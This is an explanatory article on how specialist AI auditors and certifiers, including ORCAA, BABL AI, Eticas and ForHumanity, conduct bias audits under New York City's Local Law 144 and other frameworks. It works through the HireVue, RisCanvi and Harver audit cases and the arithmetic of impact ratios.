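# Specialist AI auditors and certifiers: how ORCAA, BABL AI, Holistic AI, Credo AI, Eticas and ForHumanity work, earn money and define independence

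## The six organisations and the New York law that gave them work

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that runs it, and ends in a finding that other people can rely on. Most audited systems make or shape decisions about individuals, such as who gets an interview, who gets a loan or what an insurer charges. Accounting firms, universities and journalists do some of this work, as does a small group of specialists. Six of the better-known specialists are ORCAA, BABL AI, Holistic AI, Credo AI, Eticas and ForHumanity. They offer quite different things, though people tend to mention them together.

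ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing) is the consultancy of Cathy O'Neil, the data scientist who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), a critique of big data. Its website lists audits, bias testing, governance advice and training for private companies and public agencies. BABL AI is an assurance firm, meaning it issues formal conclusions on whether something meets stated criteria. Its chief executive, Shea Brown, writes in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (2026) that the firm was founded in 2018 and has a particular focus on hiring tools.

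Holistic AI mainly sells governance software that companies use to record their AI systems, test them and document compliance. Holistic AI's *Our Foundation* traces the company to University College London, where its founders, Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim, were researchers. A 2026 conference biography, HumanX's *Emre Kazim*, dates the founding to 2020 and lists Kazim as co-chief executive. Credo AI, which Navrina Singh founded, sells similar software. Eticas, Gemma Galdón-Clavell's firm, is known for adversarial audits, which auditors carry out without the system owner's cooperation.

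ForHumanity, Ryan Carrier's non-profit, writes audit criteria. Its *Independent Audit of AI systems* assigns the checking to separate certifying bodies.

| Organisation | Founder or head | Founded | Form | What it sells or publishes | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAA | Cathy O'Neil, chief executive | No date on its home page; O'Neil has consulted since 2012 | Consultancy | Algorithmic audits, bias audits, governance advice, training | Audit report with recommendations, or a bias audit report |
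| BABL AI | Shea Brown, chief executive | 2018 | Assurance firm | Bias audits, other AI assurance, training | Assurance report with a formal conclusion |
| Holistic AI | Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim, founders | 2020 | Software company | Governance platform, bias audits | Software, or bias audit results |
| Credo AI | Navrina Singh, founder | 2020 | Software company | Governance platform | Software and the compliance records it holds |
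| Eticas | Gemma Galdón-Clavell, founder | 2012 | Consultancy with a related foundation | Audits, including adversarial ones | Audit report |
| ForHumanity | Ryan Carrier, founder | 2016 | Non-profit | Audit criteria and certification schemes | Criteria for a certificate that another body would issue |

The clearest difference between the organisations is in the last column. A company that buys a governance platform gets records made by its own staff, while one that buys an audit gets an outside opinion it can show to a regulator or a customer.

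### Audit, assessment and certification

Practitioners disagree about how broadly to use the word "audit". In the sense used above, an audit produces a finding or opinion for outsiders. In an assessment, the reviewer lists and ranks a system's risks, usually for the client, without giving a pass or fail. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system or organisation meets a published set of criteria.

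A third-party auditor is outside the relationship between a system's supplier and its customer and has safeguards against conflicts of interest. Neither a vendor's own testing team nor a bank that inspects a tool before buying it qualifies.

ForHumanity uses the word "audit" strictly, which shows why some people in the field will not call an assessment an audit. It models AI audits on financial audits, in which an outside accountant checks a company's books against rules the company did not write. ForHumanity wants criteria with only two possible results, compliant or non-compliant. Either the market adopts those criteria through common practice or a government authority approves them, and independent certifying bodies then check compliance at regular intervals.

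By ForHumanity's standard, the "Algorithmic Audit" that ORCAA sells is an assessment rather than an audit. ORCAA also describes it as an assessment of the risks in one particular use of a system. The work starts from the Ethical Matrix, a grid with stakeholders on one axis and concerns on the other. The client gets a report that identifies high-priority issues and recommends ways to measure and reduce them.

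The complaint is that an outsider cannot rely on the result. If a reviewer reports that a hiring tool poses "elevated risk" to older applicants, a regulator cannot tell whether the tool met any standard, and an equally competent reviewer might have rated the risk lower. If the criterion is instead that the employer published its test results before first using the tool, two auditors with the same evidence should give the same answer, and an outsider can rely on it without knowing either of them.

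ORCAA's reply, found among its stated principles, is that no universal checklist for auditing algorithms can exist, because too much depends on who uses a system and for what. The dispute is over whether anyone can write down in advance the criteria that matter in a given setting. If someone can, yes-or-no answers make systems comparable, but an auditor can tick every criterion and still miss a harm nobody has thought of yet. Readers learn more from what a report concludes, and for whom, than from which of the two words it uses.

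### What Local Law 144 requires

"Bias audit" is a legal term in New York City. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's or agency's website. Holistic AI's *Navigating New York City's Local Law 144* calls it the first law of its kind. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, and enforcement began on 5 July that year.

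The law appeals to the specialists because it requires a large class of employers to obtain an independent audit every year. ORCAA, BABL AI and Holistic AI all advertise bias audits for this purpose.

The New York law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, then defined "substantially assist" narrowly. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the software's output meets the definition only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human ones. On a plain reading, an employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview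 falls outside the law.

The law covers screening at any stage, not only the final decision. But a candidate is someone who has applied for a specific position, so DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), exempts software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply. The job must be located at an office in the city, at least part of the time, or be a remote job associated with an office there. The law also covers employment agencies located in the city.

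**Who must commission the audit.** The employer or agency that uses the tool must have it audited. The vendor that built the tool has no such duty, but it may arrange an audit, and many do because one audit can serve several customers. An employer may rely on an audit of other companies' data only if it also gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before. Brown therefore tells employers that a vendor's audit generally does not cover them. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors.

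The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain why. DCWP has set no threshold for statistical significance and no requirements for test data.

DCWP's guidance flatly prohibits audits from using inferred demographic data, such as an applicant's sex guessed from a first name. Yet ORCAA, in the part of its site about Local Law 144, offers to infer race, ethnicity or gender for clients that hold no such records. Brown also lists inference as an option when the data are missing, but warns that the rules differ between jurisdictions. The absence of requirements for test data may leave room for inference, but this is hard to reconcile with DCWP's guidance.

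**What the public sees.** Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit, or a clearly labelled link to one, on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data and an explanation of the data, and the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each category. It also states how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must post the date it began using the tool next to the summary, and keep both up for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The law does not require the employer to publish the full audit report.

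Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will consider. The law requires the notice to let candidates request an alternative selection process, but DCWP's rules state that employers don't have to provide one.

The New York law sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and for any other violation on the same day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, as is each missing notice. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could therefore owe up to $44,000 ($500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29), before any penalties for missing notices.

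The 2023 rules look settled for now. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers July 2026 to June 2027, proposes changes for pedicabs, funeral homes and tax preparers but none for hiring tools.

### The impact ratio

The arithmetic at the centre of a New York bias audit is short. For each group the auditor works out a rate, and then compares it with the rate of the most successful group:

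impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest group's rate

The rate used depends on the tool. If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor uses the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who move forward or receive a given classification. For example, if a hypothetical employer's software screens 200 men and 160 women and passes 80 of the men and 48 of the women, the selection rate is 80/200, or 40%, for men and 48/160, or 30%, for women. Men have the highest rate, so their ratio is 1.00, and the women's is 30/40, or 0.75.

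If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This turns a scale into a yes-or-no result without anyone having to know the employer's actual cutoff, but the median may be far from that cutoff. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each land above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. The ratio is still 1.00 if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and all 20 are men.

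The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined, so Hispanic women, for example, get their own figure. The combined figures can be very different from the others. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Women have a ratio of 0.82 compared with men, which seems tolerable. But in the combined table, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, because 25% of them score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men.

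That 25% is three people out of twelve, however, and in groups this small one person can change the ratio a lot. In another of the agency's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women pass a résumé screen, and their pass rate is 0.789 times that of white men. If one more had passed, the ratio would have been about 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do, but the summary must then include a justification and still report the group's size and rate.

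Readers of these tables usually look for 0.80. The number comes from the four-fifths rule, a benchmark that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has used to look for adverse impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages one group. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. In the invented example, four-fifths of 40% is 32%, so the women's 30% is too low. The software would have had to pass 52 women instead of 48 to meet the benchmark.

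A ratio below 0.80 is not in itself a violation. Brown describes 0.80 as the point at which closer scrutiny begins. The ratio measures a difference in outcomes but does not show the cause. More of the men may have held a licence that the job legally requires, or the gap may be due to chance. If 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women are selected, the ratio is also 0.75, and selecting one more woman would close the gap.

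Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so a tool cannot fail the audit. Under this law, an employer may publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the software, and DCWP confirms that the law requires no particular action on the results. Federal, state and city anti-discrimination laws still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination claims to the New York City Commission on Human Rights.

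## Audits that start from possible harms: ORCAA and Eticas

ORCAA and Eticas first try to find out who a system could harm and how, then decide what to test. By contrast, New York chose the metric for its bias audits in advance, so auditors there have little say in what to measure. ORCAA often works for the company that runs the system, while Eticas is better known for adversarial audits.

### The Ethical Matrix

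ORCAA's audits start with the question "For whom could this fail?", as O'Neil explained in *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023), a statement to a US Senate forum. The auditor first defines one use of the system, meaning who uses it, where, and to make which decision. The same software can need different audits depending on the setting. In *Auditing as policy* (2023), a note for the OECD, O'Neil gives the example of a diabetes risk score, which a doctor can use to keep a patient well and an employer can use as a pretext for not hiring someone.

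The auditor then lists the groups that the system affects, inside and outside the company, and asks each group how the system could fail or benefit them. The answers go into the Ethical Matrix. According to ORCAA's slides *Algorithm Audits* (2025), the auditor next colours the cells by priority, weighs the trade-offs, and writes statistical tests and remedies for the worst risks.

Take the hypothetical employer whose software screened 200 men and 160 women, and suppose that the software scores recorded video answers. A small matrix might look like this:

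| Stakeholder | Qualified people get rejected | Outcomes differ between groups | The test is hard to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women applicants | High: they lose jobs they could do | High: fewer of them get interviews | Low |
| Applicants with a speech impairment | High: the software may misread their answers | Medium: the employer has no disability data | High: some may give up |
| Employer | Medium: it misses good staff | High: it may face discrimination claims | Low |

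The auditor designs checks for the "high" cells. The auditor can compare selection rates to look for unequal outcomes. Recruiters can look for wrongful rejections by reviewing a sample of rejected applicants without seeing the software's scores. The auditor would probably have to recruit people with speech impairments and watch them try the test to find out whether they can take it at all. Of these checks, New York requires only the comparison of selection rates.

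The ranking relies on judgement, which is why ForHumanity objects to this kind of review. The grid also depends on who is interviewed. If nobody interviews an applicant with a speech impairment, the grid may have no row for such applicants.

### The cockpit

An audit describes a system at one moment, but applicants and software change, so ORCAA also helps clients build what it calls a cockpit, a set of metrics that staff watch while the system runs. Each serious concern gets a metric (a "dial"), a worst acceptable value (a "redline") and a planned response.

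An auditor has to decide what each dial should measure. In the OECD note, O'Neil imagines software that gives applicants a "fit score" from 1 to 100 and sorts them into low, medium and high tiers, after which managers choose whom to interview. To check for gender bias, an auditor could compare average scores, the share of women and men in each tier, or the share who get interviews. These measures can give different results. Women might have the same average score as men but rarely reach the top tier, or reach it just as often but get fewer interviews because of the managers' choices. O'Neil would include all three measures in the cockpit if all three matter.

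The employer in the example might set a warning at an impact ratio of 0.85 and a redline at 0.80. At the warning, an analyst would look for a cause. At the redline, the software would stop rejecting people automatically and recruiters would take over. Without these planned responses, the employer would have no obligation to act on the ratio.

ORCAA's slides use Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice as a case study. The harm was that Meta's system showed housing ads unequally by race and gender. The metric uses earth mover's distance to compare the people eligible to see an ad with those who saw it. This distance measures how much of one distribution would have to shift to match the other. The targets tighten over time, and an independent monitor checks them.

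### Explainable Fairness

An audit can show that men and women get different results, but the employer may have a good reason for the difference. ORCAA decides whether such differences are fair using a procedure called Explainable Fairness, which has three steps: choose a protected class, choose an outcome, then measure the differences and try to explain them. If the auditor finds no large difference, the verdict is "fair". If there is one, the parties discuss whether a legitimate factor could explain it. The auditor adjusts for that factor and measures again, repeating this as often as necessary. If a large difference remains that nobody can justify, the verdict is "unfair".

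In the invented example the software selected 40% of men and 30% of women, an impact ratio of 0.75. Now suppose that some applicants hold a professional credential:

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| With the credential | 60 of 100 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Without the credential | 20 of 100 (20%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| All | 80 of 200 (40%) | 48 of 160 (30%) |

Men and women with the same credential status do equally well. The overall gap arises because the software strongly favours people who hold the credential, and half the men hold it but only a quarter of the women do.

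A New York audit would report 0.75 whether or not the credential is relevant to the job, so the figure does not settle whether the software is fair. If the job is driving a lorry and the credential is the licence, the employer has a good explanation for the gap. But if the job is answering telephones and the credential is a certificate that few women in the trade were ever encouraged to take, the software favours applicants for something irrelevant that men happen to have more often.

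Statistics therefore cannot determine how big a difference has to be before it matters, or which explanations for it are legitimate. ORCAA suggests deciding which explanations are legitimate through a structured negotiation, for example with a balancing test. Who takes part matters a great deal, because an employer could keep proposing factors until the gap disappeared. One such factor could be years of unbroken employment, which would "explain" a gap between men and women partly by penalising maternity leave.

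The advantage is that the audit can reach a conclusion that a layperson can dispute. In O'Neil's hypothetical example, an audit concludes that student loan interest rates were fair, meaning that the average rate differed by less than one percentage point between racial groups after accounting for credit scores. Someone who thinks one point is too much, or that credit scores are themselves unfair, can object to that part of the definition.

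### What O'Neil thinks an audit cannot do

O'Neil has long argued against a universal checklist. In the OECD note, O'Neil said the method works "pretty well" for something narrow like a hiring algorithm, but considered ChatGPT and Facebook's news feed impossible to audit comprehensively because they have too many users and purposes for anyone to fill in the grid. For these systems, O'Neil proposed examining the most serious pairs of stakeholder and concern, such as teenagers and disordered eating, one at a time.

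O'Neil's position in 2026 looks much the same. ORCAA now advertises audits of generative AI, but each covers a specific use case. In Frazier and O'Neil's *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill* (2026), a Lawfare podcast from May, O'Neil again rejected auditing by checklist and discussed how an audit can create a false sense of security. O'Neil's work on chatbots, through the non-profit OCEAN, also concerns specific harms to particular people. It includes helping a lawyer for parents whose children killed themselves after talking to a chatbot.

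In July, on the Super Data Science Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026), O'Neil recommended measuring everything one can think of that could go wrong, because a single number is easy to game. O'Neil had seen this in finance, where firms could game value at risk, a measure of likely losses, by pushing their risk into the extreme cases it left out. O'Neil also wants companies to run a new algorithm alongside the human process it would replace, which forces them to decide what "working well" means for either.

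### The HireVue audit

ORCAA's best-known audit is of HireVue, which sells video interview software. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the product's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software analysed candidates' recorded answers and performance in games, and scored them on eight competencies, such as communication and adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest. The audit left out HireVue's custom assessments, which the company designs around an individual client's measures of job performance.

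ORCAA spoke to HireVue's own teams, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA and HireVue then looked for concerns that would be a "dealbreaker" for somebody. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little to analyse, and analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a key reason. HireVue began scoring these by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often candidates went to a human. ORCAA's report has no figures on whether those candidates then did better or worse.

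ORCAA's main conclusion was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Outsiders have little evidence they can check. ORCAA described HireVue's bias tests, most of which predated the audit, but published no results by group. It also relied on HireVue's statements about which fixes were complete. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said the company had not limited access and that ORCAA's approach focused on how the algorithm affected stakeholders.

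The dispute began when HireVue (2021) announced the result in a press release, which quoted the favourable conclusion and called the case ORCAA had studied "representative". ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case, and had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. HireVue also announced that it had stopped using visual analysis of candidates in new assessments, which it had decided to do before the audit.

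VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reported that Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit for favourable publicity. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI systems, told The Markup that using ORCAA's analysis as marketing undermined "the legitimacy of the whole field". HireVue replied that it had published the report and specified the scenario in its press release. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, rejected Engler's charge. He later told HR Brew, in *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), that HireVue had sought independent evaluations partly to build trust. O'Neil said she could not comment.

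Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, linked the complaints to the lack of legal standards and suggested to VentureBeat that companies should have to disclose audits as they do financial statements. In this case disclosure gave only partial protection. Anyone who accepted a legal agreement could read the eight-page report and find the contradiction over "representative", and the critics were right on that point. But HireVue quoted the conclusion accurately. ORCAA itself had chosen a sweeping phrase that was well suited to a client's press release, although its audit had taken a good deal on trust.

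### How Eticas audits from outside

Eticas has two arms, a company and a foundation. The company, Eticas Inc., has been developing ways to standardise audits of automated decision systems and language models. Its draft *AI Audit Leaflet* (2026) proposes a graded summary of an audit report, modelled on food labels and medicine leaflets. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) also aims to turn lists of AI risks into something auditors can use. Eticas Foundation publishes the adversarial audits.

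Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) calls an audit "internal" or "second-party" if an independent auditor works with the developer, and reserves "third-party" for adversarial audits. Most other people would call both kinds of audit third-party if the auditor had proper safeguards.

An adversarial auditor can start only once a system is in use and its effects are visible. The guide sets out seven methods, of which these five do most of the work:

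| Method | What the auditor does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Sends many queries to a website or app and records the results | Patterns, such as different prices in different areas | The reason for a pattern; the platform may also detect the queries and respond unusually |
| Sock-puppet accounts | Creates fake users with different characteristics | Whether the system treats those profiles differently | Exactly how it treats real users, who bring cookies and a history |
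| Crowdsourced data | Collects records that real users donate | What those users actually see | The source of a bias, or what happens to people who did not volunteer |
| Comparison of outputs | Compares predictions with later events, or one system with another | How often and for whom the system is wrong | What the errors do to people |
| Interviews and observation | Talks to users, staff and affected people | Harms and working practices that no dataset records | A definite answer on whether the system is biased |

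The other two are experiments with recruited users and reviews of public source code. Code gives firmer evidence of how a system works, but owners rarely publish it. Scraping and fake accounts may be illegal in some places, so the auditor has to check the law and the platform's terms first.

Auditors usually combine methods because each leaves a gap. Eticas could not get the original database when it audited VioGén, the system Spanish authorities use to assess the danger to victims of gender-based violence. It used public homicide records instead, while the Ana Bella Foundation, a civil society group, interviewed women who had suffered violence. Homicide records can reveal dangers that the system missed, but they leave out the women it correctly judged to be safe.

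Since 2023 the foundation has focused more on the people affected. Eticas Foundation says its 2026 guide to community-led audits builds on the earlier guide and covers seven cases in four countries. Women in AI's *Empowering Communities to Audit AI* (2025) describes a December 2025 version for the DIVERSIFAIR project that still has seven methods and assumes no inside access.

*Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, divides the work into nine steps. Auditors and the community choose a system, study its context and identify everyone involved. They then check what data they can lawfully get, form alliances and design the tests. Finally, they collect and analyse the data and write recommendations. Community members help set the research questions and can supply knowledge an auditor lacks, such as a system's quirks or the habits of the office that uses it. They have the largest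 role in experiments with real users and the smallest in reviewing code.

Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also advise planning for what follows the audit, such as a lawsuit or a campaign. This makes it more likely that someone will use the findings. But some of the people designing the audit may then want a particular answer, so outsiders need to be able to repeat the analysis. The foundation says on its *Community-Led AI Audits* page that it publishes all the data from these audits.

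### RisCanvi and the ride-hailing apps

Catalan prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. It combines weighted characteristics into a risk level, which can influence parole decisions. The full version has 43 items, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. The prison administration considered adding machine learning but concluded that the improvement would be too small.

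Eticas audited RisCanvi with Irídia, a human rights group. It interviewed inmates, lawyers and psychologists, and analysed data on 3,600 prisoners released in 2015, which the team called the only public dataset available (Euronews, 2024). Eticas Foundation's *Automating (In)Justice* describes the data analysis as a comparison of RisCanvi's results with public data on inmates and reoffending. Eticas found "substantial deficiencies" in the tool's reliability and concluded that RisCanvi did not give inmates, lawyers, judges or the authorities the assurances they need.

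Official figures from a 2014 report put RisCanvi's sensitivity at 77% and its specificity at 57%. On the standard definitions, the tool rated 77% of those who went on to reoffend, and 43% of those who did not, as medium or high risk. AlgorithmWatch explains the 77% as the share of flagged inmates who reoffended, which is a different quantity. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 released prisoners reoffend. RisCanvi would flag 154 of them and 344 of the other 800, so 31% of the people it flagged would reoffend.

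Whether that is too poor to use depends partly on the alternative. The Catalan authorities reported a 16-month trial with 675 prisoners and a comparison group of 225. According to an earlier Eticas Foundation note on the tool, they claimed that reliability rose from 67% with clinical judgement alone to 75% with the algorithm's support. They made this claim long before the audit, and it doesn't answer Eticas's findings, but the audit's data don't refute it either. The data come from a single year of releases, six years after RisCanvi came into use, so they offer little basis for comparing decisions with and without the tool. They also can't show what someone refused parole would have done if released sooner. The evidence supports serious doubts about relying on the score, but it doesn't show that unaided staff would do better.

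The audit of Uber, Cabify and Bolt combined scraping with interviews. Eticas Foundation accuses the ride-hailing apps of fixing prices, exploiting drivers and discriminating on price, including by charging people in poorer neighbourhoods more. Scraped fares are good evidence of what the apps charge in different places but weaker evidence of price-fixing, because companies with the same costs and demand may set similar prices without coordinating. The foundation's page of audit partners features the Taxi Project, whose trade competes with the apps, which is another reason to check the data behind the accusations.

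### Access, and who chooses the question

An auditor invited by a system's owner can obtain records that outsiders cannot. ORCAA could learn how HireVue handled silent videos, which an outside auditor like Eticas would have struggled to discover using fake candidates. But access helps only if the auditor uses it, and ORCAA apparently could have examined HireVue's code and training data but did not. Eticas had no such access to RisCanvi and had to rely on what the authorities had made public.

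The client also helps decide what the audit examines. ORCAA agrees on a use case with the company before it interviews outsiders, and the two then discuss which concerns to prioritize. ORCAA's audit of HireVue did not cover the company's custom assessments. In a community-led audit, the people affected can propose which system to audit and help write the questions, and the owner cannot exclude an awkward product or hold back the report.

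That freedom limits how far the results generalise. Communities bring Eticas the systems that already worry them, and Eticas picks those with a large social impact and some route to the data. A string of damning reports on systems chosen this way would not show how often AI systems in general go wrong, just as a favourable report on one HireVue product does not show whether the company's other products are sound.

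## Audits against written criteria, and the software that supports them

BABL AI and ForHumanity start with a law or standard instead of a list of possible harms. They break it into written requirements, and an auditor decides whether a company has met each one. BABL AI has done New York bias audits this way since 2022. ForHumanity writes requirements for other auditors to use. It is still waiting for European regulators to approve its data protection scheme.

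### The criterion audit

BABL AI calls its method a criterion audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by Lam, Lange, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues at BABL AI (2024), defines this as an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law or standard. The paper requires the audit to measure compliance with a particular framework, using public, standardised criteria that an auditor can verify from evidence. Auditors must have standardised training and accreditation, and the results must be public, at least in restricted form.

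Local Law 144 requires only a comparison of outcomes between groups, which BABL AI considers too narrow. BABL AI's own criteria for the law are divided into testing, governance and risk. The testing criteria cover the data, the choice of metric and the calculations. The governance criteria require the company to have a person or committee that is accountable for bias risks, can influence the product and already had that role before the audit. The risk criteria require the company to have worked out how its tool could lead to biased decisions.

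The auditors are supposed to share findings across these groups. Lam and colleagues give a hypothetical example of hiring software that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact the people on page one. An auditor who learns this from the risk assessment should tell the colleague checking the statistics. If the company had counted everyone on the list as "selected", its impact ratios would not reflect the advantage of appearing on page one.

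The auditor first scopes the engagement, using a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a provisional opinion, asking for more evidence where needed. To verify the documents, the auditor might read official message logs or watch an employee rerun a calculation. The auditor then reaches a final opinion and drafts a report showing whether the company met each criterion. The company may correct factual errors in the draft before the auditor publishes it.

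An important difference between audits is who runs the tests. In a direct engagement, the auditor tests the system, with access to the model or to the people it affects. In an attestation engagement, the client tests its own system and the auditor checks the work. Lam and colleagues call their versions "direct assessment" and "indirect verification". They accept that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping, but think verification can be more efficient when the client has its own audit team. They designed the New York criteria for indirect verification.

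BABL AI also borrows from accounting when it gathers evidence and writes reports. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on matters other than financial statements, covers how to report an opinion and what makes criteria suitable: they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. It contains no test for bias in hiring software, so an auditor can follow it closely and still use undemanding criteria.

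### What BABL AI checked at Harver

Harver sells hiring software in which applicants play short games. The software measures behavioural traits, compares them with a model for the job and gives recruiters one of three recommendations: Do Not Recommend, Recommend or Highly Recommend. BABL AI's audit report, dated 17 July 2025, accompanies pymetrics' short customer guide, *Understanding Your Assessment*.

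This was an attestation engagement. Harver ran the tests in June 2025 on data from 2024. BABL AI inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed employees and watched some of the analysis. Harver counted applicants as selected if they scored above the 50th percentile, the default cutoff for a Recommend.

| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 164,014 | 54.5% | 1.000 |
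| Women | 119,242 | 54.0% | 0.992 |
| Black or African American | 16,908 | 59.0% | 1.000 |
| White | 63,086 | 57.1% | 0.967 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 15,030 | 54.2% | 0.918 |
| Asian | 58,958 | 53.9% | 0.914 |

The published ratios for sex and race combined are also above 0.90. BABL AI gave Harver a pass for testing, governance and risk assessment.

The amount of missing data is more worrying. Harver did not know the race or ethnicity of 317,513 of the 474,711 applicants in the data, so the comparison by race covers only a third of them. The combined comparison covers 30%. This matters little if the missing applicants did about as well as the others in their group, but readers can't check this from the published figures. BABL AI's criteria require a justification for treating the data as representative. BABL AI accepted Harver's justification, but the report does not include it.

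Leaving out small groups also raised some of the ratios. The highest selection rate in the combined table, 64.5%, is for 138 Native American and Alaska Native women, who make up less than 2% of the data. If they were the benchmark, the ratio for Hispanic men would fall from 0.917 to 0.83. New York's rules allow this exclusion, and a rate based on 138 people is not very precise.

BABL AI gave a narrow opinion, concluding that Harver had prepared its bias testing and results in accordance with the criteria "in all material respects". It gave "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence but no guarantee that the auditor caught every important error. A tool with a ratio below 0.80 can still pass if the company justifies the result. A company can also pass the risk section even if it lists its safeguards against a risk as "unknown".

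BABL AI tested for bias only by sex and race, not by age, disability or any other protected characteristic. It took no position on whether the New York law covers Harver's software, and it expressly did not certify the model as "bias-free". Harver nevertheless tells customers in its guide that the findings show compliance, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". Like HireVue, Harver claimed more than the audit had established, but this time the auditor's report contained an explicit disclaimer.

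DCWP bans inferred demographic data, but BABL AI's criteria accept it if the company justifies the method. Harver's report gives no sign that the company used any.

### What the method depends on

Lam and colleagues concede that criteria can be only as good as the law they are based on. They fault New York for requiring companies to disclose impact ratios but not to reduce bias. Experts also disagree about how to define fairness mathematically, so whoever writes the criteria has to choose a definition. Companies could game the criteria, though Lam and colleagues do not expect this to be an immediate problem.

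They also admit that auditors learn to make difficult judgements largely on the job, and that little stops a firm from making its audits easy to pass. Even a pass or fail result may confuse readers. Financial auditors choose from four types of opinion with settled meanings, but AI auditors have no widely adopted equivalent.

Accreditation is probably the hardest of the four conditions to meet now. BABL AI's lead auditors hold ForHumanity's certificate for New York bias audits, but ForHumanity is a private non-profit, not a city agency.

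### How ForHumanity writes and checks a criterion

ForHumanity wants mandatory audits for all high-risk AI systems. By its own count, it has more than 2,600 contributors to draw on when writing the audit criteria. In AI Data & Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity*, Carrier said the group started work on the EU's proposed AI Act in April 2021. Members met for two hours a week, later three, to read it word by word and draft criteria. ForHumanity had by then written more than 7,000 measures for reducing risk across all its schemes.

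Each criterion uses "shall", "should" or "may". Under ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023), a company must meet every "shall" criterion. It can decline a "should" criterion if it records the risk and explains why it accepted that risk. For a "may" criterion, it records its choice and the pros and cons.

ForHumanity splits the work between separate organisations:

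| Role | What it does | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria writer (ForHumanity) | Writes and licenses criteria; trains and examines individual auditors | Act as the auditor or adviser |
| Adviser | Helps a company prepare, in private | Audit that client or guarantee that it will pass |
| Certification body | Examines the evidence and grants or refuses a certificate | Advise the company it audits |
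| Audited company | Chooses the system and supplies the evidence | Hold back relevant parts of the system |

A national accreditation service checks the certification bodies.

ForHumanity's UK data protection scheme requires a company that uses a supplier's AI component to document that the component has its own certificate. Suppose an employer buys video-scoring software. If the vendor used British people's personal data to develop it, acting as a "controller" (a firm that decides how and why to use such data), the software needs a controller certificate. If the vendor used no such data, it needs a standalone certificate for "processors", firms that handle data for someone else. If the vendor built it with or for the employer, it needs an "integrated" processor certificate.

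ForHumanity assigns every criterion a type of evidence: a contract, correspondence, internal records, a procedure manual, a public document or physical testing. For this requirement, an auditor would presumably want to see the vendor's current certificate, the contract identifying the software, and records of the data used to develop it. A general policy of buying certified software would not be enough, because ForHumanity does not accept high-level policies as proof that a company has put a procedure into practice.

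Two auditors should agree on whether a certificate exists and is still valid. They might disagree on which certificate the software needs, because a vendor that uses British data and builds software under contract for the employer would fit two of the descriptions. An auditor or audited company that thinks a criterion needs changing can appeal to ForHumanity. The employer cannot pass until its vendor has a certificate.

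### Still waiting for approval

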